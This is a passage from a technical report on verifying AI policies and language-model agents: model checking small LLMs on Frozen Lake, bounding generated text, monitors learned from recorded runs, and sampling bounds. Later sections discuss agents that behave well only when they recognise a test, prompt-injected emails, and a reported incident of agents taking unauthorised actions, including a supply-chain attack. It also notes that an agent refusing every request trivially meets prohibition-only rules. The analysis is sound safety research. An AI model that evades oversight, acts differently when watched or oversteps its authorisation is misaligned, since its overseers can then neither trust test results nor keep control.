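Still, a large number of dimensions does not make a proof impossible. The energy argument for a mass on a spring works just as well for a million separate masses, and the proof stays short because energy has the same simple form however many there are. An optimist can hope that AI will find similar quantities for learned policies, now that it can write very long proofs about software. The certificate papers from 2026 do not test this hope, because they search for certificates using numerical optimisation or neural-network training, not AI provers. But the spring also has simple equations that apply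 everywhere, whereas a trained network has millions of numbers that nobody chose for a reason.

The original console games would be a good place to look for progress. Each is a complete program of a few kilobytes, which can serve as an exact world model. A convincing result would prove a useful bound on the probability of losing for a policy that acts on the game's full images and was not trained with verification in mind. If the policy lost 1% of simulated games, for example, a proven upper bound of 2% would be impressive, while a bound of 90% would add little. The proof would have to apply to the unsimplified game, because simplifying the game is what currently makes such problems small enough to check.

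Slower growth in computation as dimensions are added could also be a sign of progress. Kong and colleagues' program became about 20 times slower with each added dimension. If a new method could go from five dimensions to 50 with only a few hundred times as much computation, and still cover every state, state explosion would no longer be the main obstacle for many robots and vehicles. The variables would have to affect one another, though, because 50 independent variables can be checked separately.

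## What happens when the policy is a language model

The query method from the first section only needs a policy to return an action for each state. A language model can do that, so it can replace the trained network without changing the mathematics. In 2025 Gross and two colleagues tried this with five small open models on three simple tasks. They also applied model checking to the text a language model writes.

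### From state to prompt to action

A trained network takes numbers as input and a language model takes text, so ordinary software has to translate in both directions. For each state, the program works like this:

1. An encoder writes the state into a prompt, together with the rules of the task and an instruction to answer with the name of one action.
2. The language model replies.
3. A parser looks for a valid action in the reply. If it finds none, it uses a default action or reports an error.

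The program then adds the possible next states to the chain as before, and Storm checks the resulting chain. Storm's result applies to the encoder, the model and the parser together, so rewording the prompt creates a new policy to verify.

In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one and must avoid four holes. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. In the other two tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader in a simplified stock market must not go bankrupt. For comparison, Gross and colleagues checked a network trained by reinforcement learning on each task. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

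| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

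On Frozen Lake, four of the five language models did little better than chance. They fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, even though the prompt gave them the position of every hole. An agent that picks every move at random falls in with probability 0.986. The trained network played about as well as possible. It fell in with probability 0.18, and no policy can reach the goal with probability above 14/17, or about 0.82.

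In the taxi task, every language model scored exactly 0 or 1. Their chains have as many transitions as states, so each state has a single successor and the outcome is fixed. The trained network's chain branches, with 507 transitions from 252 states. The comparison is uneven because the prompt told the language models only to avoid running out of fuel by reaching the gas station, while the trained network's rewards also depended on picking up and delivering passengers. DeepSeek-R1 gave two unusable replies in this task, so its score of 0 may be partly due to the parser's default action.

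All five models were small enough to run on a single PC, so their scores are not evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the method works on language models at all, and they succeeded.

### A policy that is safe because it goes nowhere

Mistral's score of 0 on Frozen Lake, which looks like the best result in the table, comes from a policy that never leaves the top row. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, and on this grid the only policy that produces such a chain is to answer "up" in every cell. The agent starts in the top row, where an upward move runs into the border and leaves it in place, and a slip takes it one cell to the left or right. The top row has no holes, so the agent cannot fall into one, but the goal is in the bottom row, so its probability of reaching the goal is also 0.

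The requirement was only that the agent should not fall in, and staying put is a perfectly good way to meet it. A second requirement would have exposed the problem:

P≥0.8 [ F goal ]

The trained network reaches the goal with a probability of about 0.82. Mistral never reaches it, and the other language models do so with a probability of at most 0.04.

The stock market results have the same weakness. A trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt, and the table does not show whether the three language models that scored 0 made any money. Similarly, a general agent that refuses every request satisfies any rule that only prohibits actions, so a safety bound means little without a figure for how often the agent completes its task.

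### Fixed seeds and slow replies

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program that runs the model normally draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed of the random number generator so that the same prompt always led to the same reply. They could not build a chain that included the randomness because their software did not give them access to the token probabilities. Each result therefore holds for only one seed, whereas a deployed model's replies to the same prompt usually vary.

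Suppose that Mistral answers "up" with probability 0.99 in each cell of the top row and gives some other answer with probability 0.01. Any other answer gives the agent a one-in-three chance of leaving the row, so with unlimited time it is certain to leave. Two of the four cells in the row are directly above a hole, so the probability of falling in would be at least about one half, compared with 0 if Mistral always answered "up".

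This is easy to fix for one-word answers if the token probabilities are available. The program can read the probability of each of the four moves and weight the chain accordingly, as Gross and Spieker did for trained policies. The fix is harder for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A huge number of reasoning texts can end in "up", and the probability of "up" is the sum of their probabilities, so in practice one can only estimate it by sampling. A thousand samples in a state would give the probability to within about 3 percentage points, so the chain would no longer be exact.

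Reasoning also makes the queries slow. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the smallest of the five models, but it took 15,276 seconds to process the 17 states of Frozen Lake. None of the others took more than 14 seconds. At DeepSeek-R1's rate of about 15 minutes per state, the 5,209 states of the platelet chain would take 54 days, and the million states of the obstacle task about 28 years. Better hardware would greatly shorten these times.

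### Checking the text itself

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, model random text generation as a Markov chain with no environment. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds one token with the probability the language model assigns it. A separate program turns each text into a number, for example by counting gendered words or rating how positive the text sounds. The requirement is a PCTL formula about that number.

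The difficulty is how many texts there are. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token texts is 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²². Most of them are gibberish that a model would almost never write. When the researchers looked at 153 prompts, they found that the three likeliest next tokens had a combined probability of over 90% on average for Google's Gemma models. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, therefore follows only the likeliest tokens at each step:

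1. Sort the possible next tokens by probability.
2. Keep them in that order until their combined probability reaches a threshold α.
3. Stop earlier if the number of tokens kept reaches a cap k.
4. Send all the remaining probability to a leftover state, where the text ends.

Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and α is 0.8. The tool keeps the first three, which add up to 0.85, and the leftover state gets 0.15. With a cap of two tokens, it would keep only the first two, which add up to 0.75, and the leftover state would get 0.25.

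In the largest experiment, the text started with "The player won because" and the tool computed the probability that the next five tokens would lean towards male terms. With α at 0.8 and a cap of 15 tokens, the chain for Mistral-7B had about 260,000 states. The experiment took over 13 hours on a server with 2 terabytes of memory. About half of that time was spent encoding the chain from the model's probabilities, and the rest was spent building and checking it in Storm. The probability was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms.

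Another experiment started with the opening words of *Lolita* and measured how closely the next five tokens followed the novel. Gemma-7B produced a near match with probability 0.33, compared with 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B. This has some practical interest because a model that reproduces a protected text may violate copyright. But a developer would want to know the probability for whole pages, and no experiment in the study went beyond ten tokens.

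### What the cut-off leaves out

A text contributes to the 0.0365 only if its tokens passed the cut-off. Keeping at least 0.8 of the probability at each of five steps guarantees

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

of the total. Up to 0.67 may have gone to leftover states, where the tool counts no male terms. The guaranteed share is smaller still if the cap of 15 tokens ever stopped the tool before it reached 0.8. The reported 0.0365 is therefore a lower bound on the probability that Mistral-7B writes such a text. Gross and colleagues call their results exact, and they are exact for the process with the cut-off, but the model itself draws from its whole vocabulary.

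A safety claim requires an upper bound, which one more query on the same chain could provide by counting every leftover state as a failure. For Mistral-7B, that bound could be as high as 0.71 even if the cap had no effect. Reporting the range as 0.04 to 0.71 would show developers how little the calculation had settled.

A smaller experiment roughly indicates the actual loss. The researchers checked two-token texts from Gemma-2B with α at 0.9. With a cap too high to have any effect, the chain had 9,637 states and the computed probability was 0.005, compared with 499 states and 0.004 with a cap of nine tokens. The cap removed about 95% of the states and perhaps a fifth of the probability, although the loss is uncertain because the published probabilities have only one significant digit.

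Rare harms are especially easy to miss, because the cut-off discards the least likely tokens first. If a model reveals a password once in 10,000 replies, the replies that reveal it may all begin with a token that the tool never follows.

The loss grows with the length of the text. At α = 0.8, the guaranteed share after 100 tokens is about 2 in 10 billion. To keep 99% of the probability over 1,000 tokens, the tool could lose only about 0.001% per step, which would require following many more tokens at each step.

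For a probability as large as 0.0365, ordinary sampling seems better. One could sample 10,000 five-token continuations from the model and count the ones that lean male. This takes 50,000 tokens, leaves nothing out, and estimates the probability to within about 0.004 with 95% confidence.

The cut-off becomes more attractive if the developer builds it into the deployed system. If the program that runs the model draws only from the tokens that pass, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, no probability is left out and the result is exact. Software for running language models commonly offers a setting like this. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but chose to stay closer to the model's own probabilities. For verification, changing the system to fit the proof is a sensible compromise. However, the number of possible texts still grows with their length. Even with two permitted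 tokens at each step, there are about 10³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

### When the state is a transcript

A language-model agent acts in an environment, like the agent in Frozen Lake, and generates text by random sampling, like the models in the second study. It also has a memory in the form of a transcript, which contains its instructions, the text it has written so far and the results its tools have returned. The model processes this transcript before each step. Anything in it can affect the next action, so for the policy to depend only on the current state, the state has to include the whole transcript.

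Model checking is efficient in the four-state example because the agent can return to A, and A is the same state every time, so a few states cover infinitely many runs. If the policy depends on the full history, each return to A is a new state and that efficiency is lost. The environment still has only four states, but after 20 steps there are 17,711 different histories in which the run has not yet ended, and after 100 steps there are about 9 × 10²⁰.

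If the state is the transcript so far, no state can occur twice in the same run, because the transcript only gets longer. Two runs share a state only while their transcripts are identical word for word. The chain therefore becomes a tree with a branch for every possible run. Checking it requires going through the runs one by one, so model checking loses its main advantage over testing.

Real systems limit the transcript's length because a model can process only so much text at once. Some drop the oldest parts or replace them with a summary. The number of states is then finite and a state could in principle recur, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 100,000 tokens.

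A verifier can treat transcripts that differ only in wording as the same state, but only if the policy responds to them in the same way. In a relevant test from the second study, the researchers replaced the word "player" in the starting text with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" and ran LLMCHECKER again with three-token texts. "Athlete" and "champ" made male-leaning text considerably more likely than "contestant" and "jock" did. These were small, older models, and newer ones may respond more consistently, but a verifier would have to prove that they do for all the transcripts it merged.

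### How long the runs are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents mainly by their time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

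Time horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Comparing these runs with LLMCHECKER's five tokens requires knowing how many tokens the agent processes.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how many tokens models use on software and cybersecurity tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that a task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week's work uses billions. Models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Research tasks can use a similar amount. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens.

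Most tokens in such a run probably don't affect its outcome. But even if only one in every hundred involved a choice that mattered, with two options each time, 13 million tokens would allow about 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ different runs. Faster computers can't close the gap between this and a five-token text.

A developer could make verification easier by limiting agents to short runs, but the agents would be less capable. AISI estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models complete cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they complete tasks of roughly 14 hours at the same rate. The loss varies by field. More tokens helped most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so a medical adviser might lose little from a limit. Even these short runs are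 far longer than anything LLMCHECKER has covered.

Limiting the agent's memory would reduce its usefulness more. METR describes debugging a complex system as a typical multi-hour task, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. A memoryless policy like those in the first study could not do this kind of work.

Verification has better prospects when a long job consists of many short, independent ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that begins each problem with an empty transcript returns to the same starting state, so a guarantee for one problem can cover all of them. If the risk is at most 1 in 100,000 per problem, it is at most 1% over the thousand. The developer would have to make sure nothing, such as a file the agent leaves behind, carries over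 from one problem to the next.

METR's runs also show how much variation a fixed seed can hide. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For each task with mixed results, a chain built with one seed would contain only one outcome.

### What could bring such agents within reach

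Some useful experiments would need few resources. For example, someone could repeat the Frozen Lake study with a current frontier model, use its token probabilities instead of a fixed seed, and check the chance of reaching the goal as well as the chance of falling into a hole. A good result would establish that a language model can be both competent and verified on a small task, but not that the same is true of longer runs.

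For generated text, a convincing advance would be upper and lower probability bounds that stay close together as the text grows. If hours of computation could bring the bounds for a 100-token text within one percentage point of each other, the number of possible texts would no longer be the decisive obstacle. This would require bounding the probability for a large group of texts at once, rather than following each text separately, probably through a proof about the network itself. So far, *Compact Proofs* has applied this kind of proof only to very small networks.

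Another possibility is to redesign the agent's memory. Instead of keeping a transcript, the agent could fill in a short form after each step, with six fields that have ten possible values each. The memory would then have a million possible contents. The chain could have up to a million times as many states as the environment, which may still be too many, but states can recur and the ordinary method applies again. Running such an agent on METR's longer tasks would test how much worse it does than one with a full transcript, and so how much performance developers would lose by making memory verifiable. The debugging example suggests that they would lose a lot, because what an agent has already tried rarely fits into a few fixed fields.

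Researchers can also leave the agent's memory unchanged and simplify their model of the agent instead. They sort its transcripts into a few categories and estimate from recorded runs how often it moves between them. If the categories predict what the agent will do next, this produces a chain that a model checker can handle in seconds.

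## Whether a model learned from an agent's past runs can stand in for the agent

The transcript of a household robot that runs on a language model may be thousands of words long, but the risk of a kitchen fire depends mostly on a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and how long the robot has been out of the room. A Markov chain estimated from recorded runs can represent just those facts, which avoids querying the language model for every possible transcript. However, a guarantee has to cover the agent's future behavior, and the chain only describes its behavior in the recorded runs.

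### From recorded runs to a warning

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor on this idea, which they first called Pro2Guard. One of their examples is a rule that the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for over ten minutes with the stove on. The method works like this:

1. Choose yes-or-no questions about the situation. Here there are three: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers becomes a state, so three questions give at most eight states.
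2. Record the agent's runs and translate each moment into a state.
3. Count the transitions. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times, so that transition gets a probability of 31/184, or about 17%.
4. Mark the unsafe states, and have PRISM compute the probability of staying safe from each of the others.
5. While the agent works, look up its current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a chosen threshold, intervene.

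The monitor can intervene by ending the task or by adding a warning to the agent's prompt, though the agent can ignore the warning. If the threshold is 0.9 and the computed probability is 0.86, for example, the monitor would add the rule, the current state and the predicted risk to the prompt.

A short record may leave out transitions that can happen, and a count of zero would make them impossible in the chain. Wang and colleagues therefore add 1 to the count of every transition they consider possible. This is cautious, but it can distort estimates from a small sample. If a state has four possible successors and the agent has passed through it 20 times without harm, an unsafe successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%.

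Tests of the monitor used simulated household tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The chain for each task was learned from 30 runs.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

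Warnings gave the best compromise, removing about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour while keeping four fifths of the completed tasks. The strictest setting was much safer, but the agent finished only one task in ten. With warnings, the monitor intervened whenever the predicted risk was above 10%, yet 14% of the behaviour was still unsafe, so the threshold does not bound the remaining risk.

The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light, so Wang and colleagues added a countdown to the state. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, and the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead. But that warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At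 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

Only the lowest threshold, 0.3, gave no false alarms. At that threshold, the seven warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them by less than a second. A warning of 0.01 seconds is no use because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to run.

### What counting can establish

The most important number from a learned chain is often just a count. Suppose someone records 1,000 runs of the careful policy from the four-state example, and 14 of them crash. Because the agent sometimes has to try again, it visits B 1,408 times in total. From there it crashes 14 times, reaches the goal 986 times and goes back to A 408 times. In the chain learned from these counts, the crash probability b satisfies

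b = 14/1,408 + (408/1,408) × b

so b = 14/1,000, which is exactly the share of runs that crashed.

Any Markov chain learned from complete runs with a common starting state reproduces the recorded share of unsafe runs, as long as nobody adds extra counts to the recorded transitions. This is because the chain's expected number of visits to each state matches the recorded average. For this one probability, model checking gives the same estimate as counting the unsafe runs, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states.

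A standard result gives that number. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the estimate is within ε of the truth, it is enough to record

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. Guarantees of this form are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For an error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives 185 runs, which is also the lowest requirement Wang and colleagues report for the driving tests. Their highest is 1,016. They used 30 runs per scenario and say plainly that this is too few to certify the chains.

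Even 185 runs, which leave an error of 10 percentage points, would not be enough for most safety claims. That error is tolerable for a robot that behaves unsafely 40% of the time, but not when the limit on unsafe behavior is 2%. Reducing the error to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.8 million runs.

A stronger guarantee, which covers the smoothed chain's predictions more generally, needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. It is not achievable for driving, where the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time and some transitions between states have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. A tiny error in one of those probabilities can greatly change the long-run prediction. The number of observations required grows with the square of the factor by which such errors are amplified, which Wang and colleagues measured at 10 million or more.

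If no run fails, counting gives a much tighter bound. An agent that fails with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)^N of getting through N independent runs without a failure. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/N

so N clean runs support, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of about 3/N:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the risk per run |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
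| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

This formula does not depend on the size of the network, its vocabulary or the length of its transcript. Three million clean runs support the same bound for the four-state agent and for one with 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts. This makes sampling attractive, because every method in the previous two sections is limited by the size of the system or the length of the text.

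If an hour-long task takes a million tokens, which is at the low end of the AI Security Institute's figures, three million runs take 3 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the runs would cost $3 million, which a large company could pay for an important agent. The company would also need a reliable way to decide whether each run was harmful, because three million transcripts are too many for people to read.

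A chain can require fewer trials than counting when a harm takes several steps. If a harm takes three steps, and each follows from the state before it 1% of the time, the overall risk is one in a million. Testers who can start the agent in any of these states need about 10,000 trials in each to estimate the 1% to within a fifth of its value, for a total of 30,000 trials instead of three million. But multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the state includes everything that connects the steps. An agent following malicious instructions from a web page may take all three steps every time, and trials that start partway through will leave out that page.

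### Whether the states leave out something that matters

A language-model agent can act on anything in its transcript, so a Markov chain with a few abstract states is accurate only if those states capture everything that affects the risk.

Wang and colleagues take the questions that define the states from the safety rule. This guarantees that the states show whether the rule has been broken, but they may omit the causes. In their kitchen example, the robot leaves the stove because someone asks it to fetch a parcel. None of the three questions is about errands, so a robot that is about to go to the front door and one that has nothing else to do are in the same state and get the same predicted risk. An engineer who thinks of this problem can add a fourth question about errands, but it is hard to know when the list is complete.

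Missing information can mislead a monitor even when the overall count is right. Suppose the agent in the four-state example is careful on its first visit to B and goes fast on every later one. Its probability of crashing is

0.01 + 0.29 × 0.053 ≈ 0.025

and a chain learned from enough runs will give that figure. It will also give 0.025 for every later visit to B, when the true risk is 0.053. A monitor that intervenes above 0.03 would never act, although the agent passes that level each time it has to try again.

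*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language-model agents, offers a way to look for problems with a model learned from past runs. Its program automatically groups the steps of recorded runs by features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. It then adds two end states, success and failure, estimates the probabilities of moving between states, and applies two tests to the resulting chain.

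One test checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one. The program fits a second chain that uses the last two states instead of one, and keeps the simpler chain if

−2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁) > 0

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the simpler and the richer chain, which measure how well each fits the data, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of probabilities estimated for each. The second term penalizes extra parameters, because a model with more of them always fits at least as well. The other test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts.

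On 30 artificial data sets generated by a Markov chain, the program accepted the chain every time. On 15 generated by a process with a two-step memory, the memory test rejected the chain every time, but the timing test never did. A chain can therefore predict when an agent will succeed but misrepresent how the agent gets there.

Passing both tests is weaker evidence than failing one. With five states and two endings, the simpler chain has 30 free probabilities and the richer one 150, so the richer chain is preferred only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 120. Thirty short runs will seldom provide enough evidence for that, so the simpler chain will usually pass by default. The memory test also covers only one extra step of history, whereas a language model's output may depend on a sentence from hundreds of steps earlier.

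*Measuring the Unmeasurable* mainly validates its chains by comparing them with runs that the program had not used for fitting. For seven types of agent, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. However, the runs were synthetic and came from true Markov chains, so the result shows only that the program can recover a chain where one exists. The paper leaves runs from real software and customer-service benchmarks for later work.

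Other researchers have a language model choose the states. *ATLAS* (2026) uses one to simplify an agent's recorded runs, then learns a probabilistic automaton from the simplified runs. This could save engineers work and may reveal distinctions they would miss, but the resulting states need the same tests.

### When the agent or its tasks change

Past runs are weak evidence about a new version of the agent, because any update to the language model, the prompt or the tools can change the risk. Strictly, the three million runs have to be repeated after each update. Wang and colleagues learn the chain before deployment and do not update it during use.

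*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model continuously as the agent runs. The program updates a Markov decision process (MDP) after each of the agent's tool calls and regularly has the model checker Storm recompute the probabilities. The paper demonstrates this on RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. RepairAgent's developers defined its states, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". In the learned model, there might be a 75% probability that the agent searches the code after forming a hypothesis and a 25% probability that it looks for similar function calls.

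AgentGuard uses the maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix a bug. In an MDP, this maximum assumes the best available action at every step, so it may be well above the agent's actual chance of success. Predicting that chance requires keeping the frequencies with which the agent chose each action, 75% and 25%, and checking the resulting chain. When the outcome is a harm, the maximum is a cautious estimate because it may overstate the risk. Koohestani presents the program as a proof of concept and reports no measured effect on safety.

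Continuous learning also reacts slowly if it gives all observations equal weight. Suppose the estimated probability of an unsafe transition is 1% after 10,000 observations, and an update to the agent then raises the true probability to 10%. After 100 more observations, the estimate has risen only to about 1.1%. Giving old data less weight makes the estimate respond faster but also makes it less certain, because it rests on fewer observations.

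New tasks can raise the risk of failure even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent fails once in a million familiar tasks and once in a hundred tasks of an unfamiliar kind. If one future task in a thousand is of the unfamiliar kind, the overall risk is about 1 in 90,000 per task. A record of only familiar tasks contains no evidence of this increase.

The 3/N rule also requires the runs to be independent, but runs often share a prompt, a test environment or a level of difficulty. Suppose a prompt works perfectly with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes every run fail. Ten runs with that prompt will all succeed with probability 0.9. If each run instead had an independent 10% risk of failure, the probability would be only 0.35. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that shared conditions can only make an unbroken series of successes more likely, so a clean record is weaker evidence than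 it would be if the runs were independent.

### Attackers and tests that the agent recognises

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one email in a million makes an agent reveal a password, a sample of three million ordinary emails might not include it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. The risk per run under attack may then be close to 1, even though the bound for ordinary email was correct. A modeller could treat incoming text as nondeterministic, but the recorded frequencies would then no longer apply to it. This is one reason to bound the risk of each action while the agent runs.

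Sampling also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but test conditions can differ and the agent may notice that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a routine test of hacking abilities, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Their results may overstate the risk of a product with its filters on.

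If the agent recognises the test, the error may go in the opposite direction. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other programs rely on). Suppose testers replayed such a scenario with a newer model, and it attacked less often but said more often that it was being tested. The testers could not tell from the attack rate alone whether the newer model was safer, or whether it recognised the test and would have acted differently outside it.

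A large sample of runs can lose most of its value if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million clean runs, only 30,000 then show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the agent recognises every test, the runs provide no bound for those situations. Testers also do not know what percentage of tests the agent recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

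Runs from actual use would avoid this problem, since they come from the situations the guarantee is about. But any harm in them is real, and it is counted only if a developer notices it.

### Gaps in the evidence, and a test that would help

Very few researchers have tried probabilistic checking on language-model agents. Of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, only ProbGuard used a probabilistic model. A later check of the search found 11 relevant works that the survey had missed, including AgentGuard. The survey gives the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings its lowest grade, "Very Low", because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. That grade means larger studies would probably find substantially different figures.

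The survey also found that existing systems verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while software tasks can take hundreds. It found no systematic attempts to attack a whole verification system, from the translation of the rules to the monitor. It also found that no one had applied conformal prediction, an established statistical method for calibrating uncertainty, to safety monitors for agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reports that most papers on monitoring propose local safeguards without connecting them to the original requirements, the simulations and the records an auditor would need.

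A more convincing study would fix the agent, the states and the chain in advance, then run the agent on tasks not used to learn the chain. Some should resemble the old tasks, and others should differ in ways likely in real use, with new tools, longer jobs, unfamiliar users and text written by attackers. The researchers would compare each predicted risk with what happened. Harm should follow about 10% of the moments at which the predicted risk is 10%. Around 900 such moments, each from a separate run, would measure the true share to within 2 percentage points.

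If the predictions failed as soon as the tasks changed, the chain would only summarize old runs and could not stand in for the agent. If they held up across several changes, developers would have good reason to trust the chain for early warning of risks of a few percent. Checking a claim that a risk is one in a million would still take millions of new runs, under conditions the agent could not tell apart from real use.

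## Whether the world and the harms in it can be modelled

A chain learned from past runs mixes the agent and its surroundings into one set of frequencies, so it goes out of date when either changes. Guaranteed safe AI uses a world model that describes only the surroundings, so a verifier can check each new agent against it. But no proof can establish that the world model is accurate, or that the safety specification covers the harms people care about. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving.

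### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much confidence to place in a proof about an imperfect model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and a proof establishes that a policy stays safe in the model for n steps. In the real world, the policy then stays safe with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

because that is the lowest probability that the model is right at every step.

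| Error per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

An error of 1 in 10,000 per step reduces the guarantee to 0.37 over 10,000 steps. To keep it at 0.99 over the same run, the error per step has to be about 1 in a million.

Errors in the model add to any risk the policy already has in the model. The careful policy in the four-state example crashes with probability 0.014 in the model, and its runs last 3.2 steps on average. An error of 0.001 per step adds at most 0.0032, so the bound is about 0.017 and the policy meets the limit of 0.02. With an error of 0.002 per step, the bound is 0.0204 and the policy fails.

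The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a disaster. A delivery robot that arrives a second later than the model predicted usually does no harm. But this is less reassuring for an agent that was trained in the model or used it to plan, because the agent may have learned to prefer situations where the model predicts better outcomes than actually occur.

### Why ordinary data do not give a bound for every step

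The total variation distance makes "wrong with probability e" exact. It is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If the careful action's true probabilities are 0.015 for crashing and 0.695 for reaching the goal, and the model's are 0.01 and 0.70, the distance is 0.005. The formula holds if this distance is at most e in every state the agent can reach, whatever happened before.

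Data from ordinary use support a much weaker claim, because they can only establish a learned model's average accuracy on the situations in the data (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025, *Deep SPI*). In the paper's example, the policy that collected the data almost never took an action that leads to a bad region. Mistakes about that region hardly affected the average, so the model could assign a reward of 20 to a state there whose true reward was negative. The best policy according to the model then went straight to the bad region.

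*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the same problem in a warehouse. A delivery robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's training data didn't include the forklifts there. If the robot took the shortcut on one delivery in 10,000 while collecting data, even a completely wrong model of the shortcut would add only 0.0001 to the average error per delivery. Once the robot takes the shortcut every time, the model is wrong on every delivery.

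Agents can also create situations that nobody has recorded. An email agent that answers every message within a second may change how people write to it, and no earlier correspondence shows what they will write.

Someone who can put the system into any state at will can get a bound that holds everywhere. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives the number of fresh samples this takes. With D states, m pairs of a state and an action, and n samples for each pair, the recorded frequencies are within

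√[(D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / 2n]

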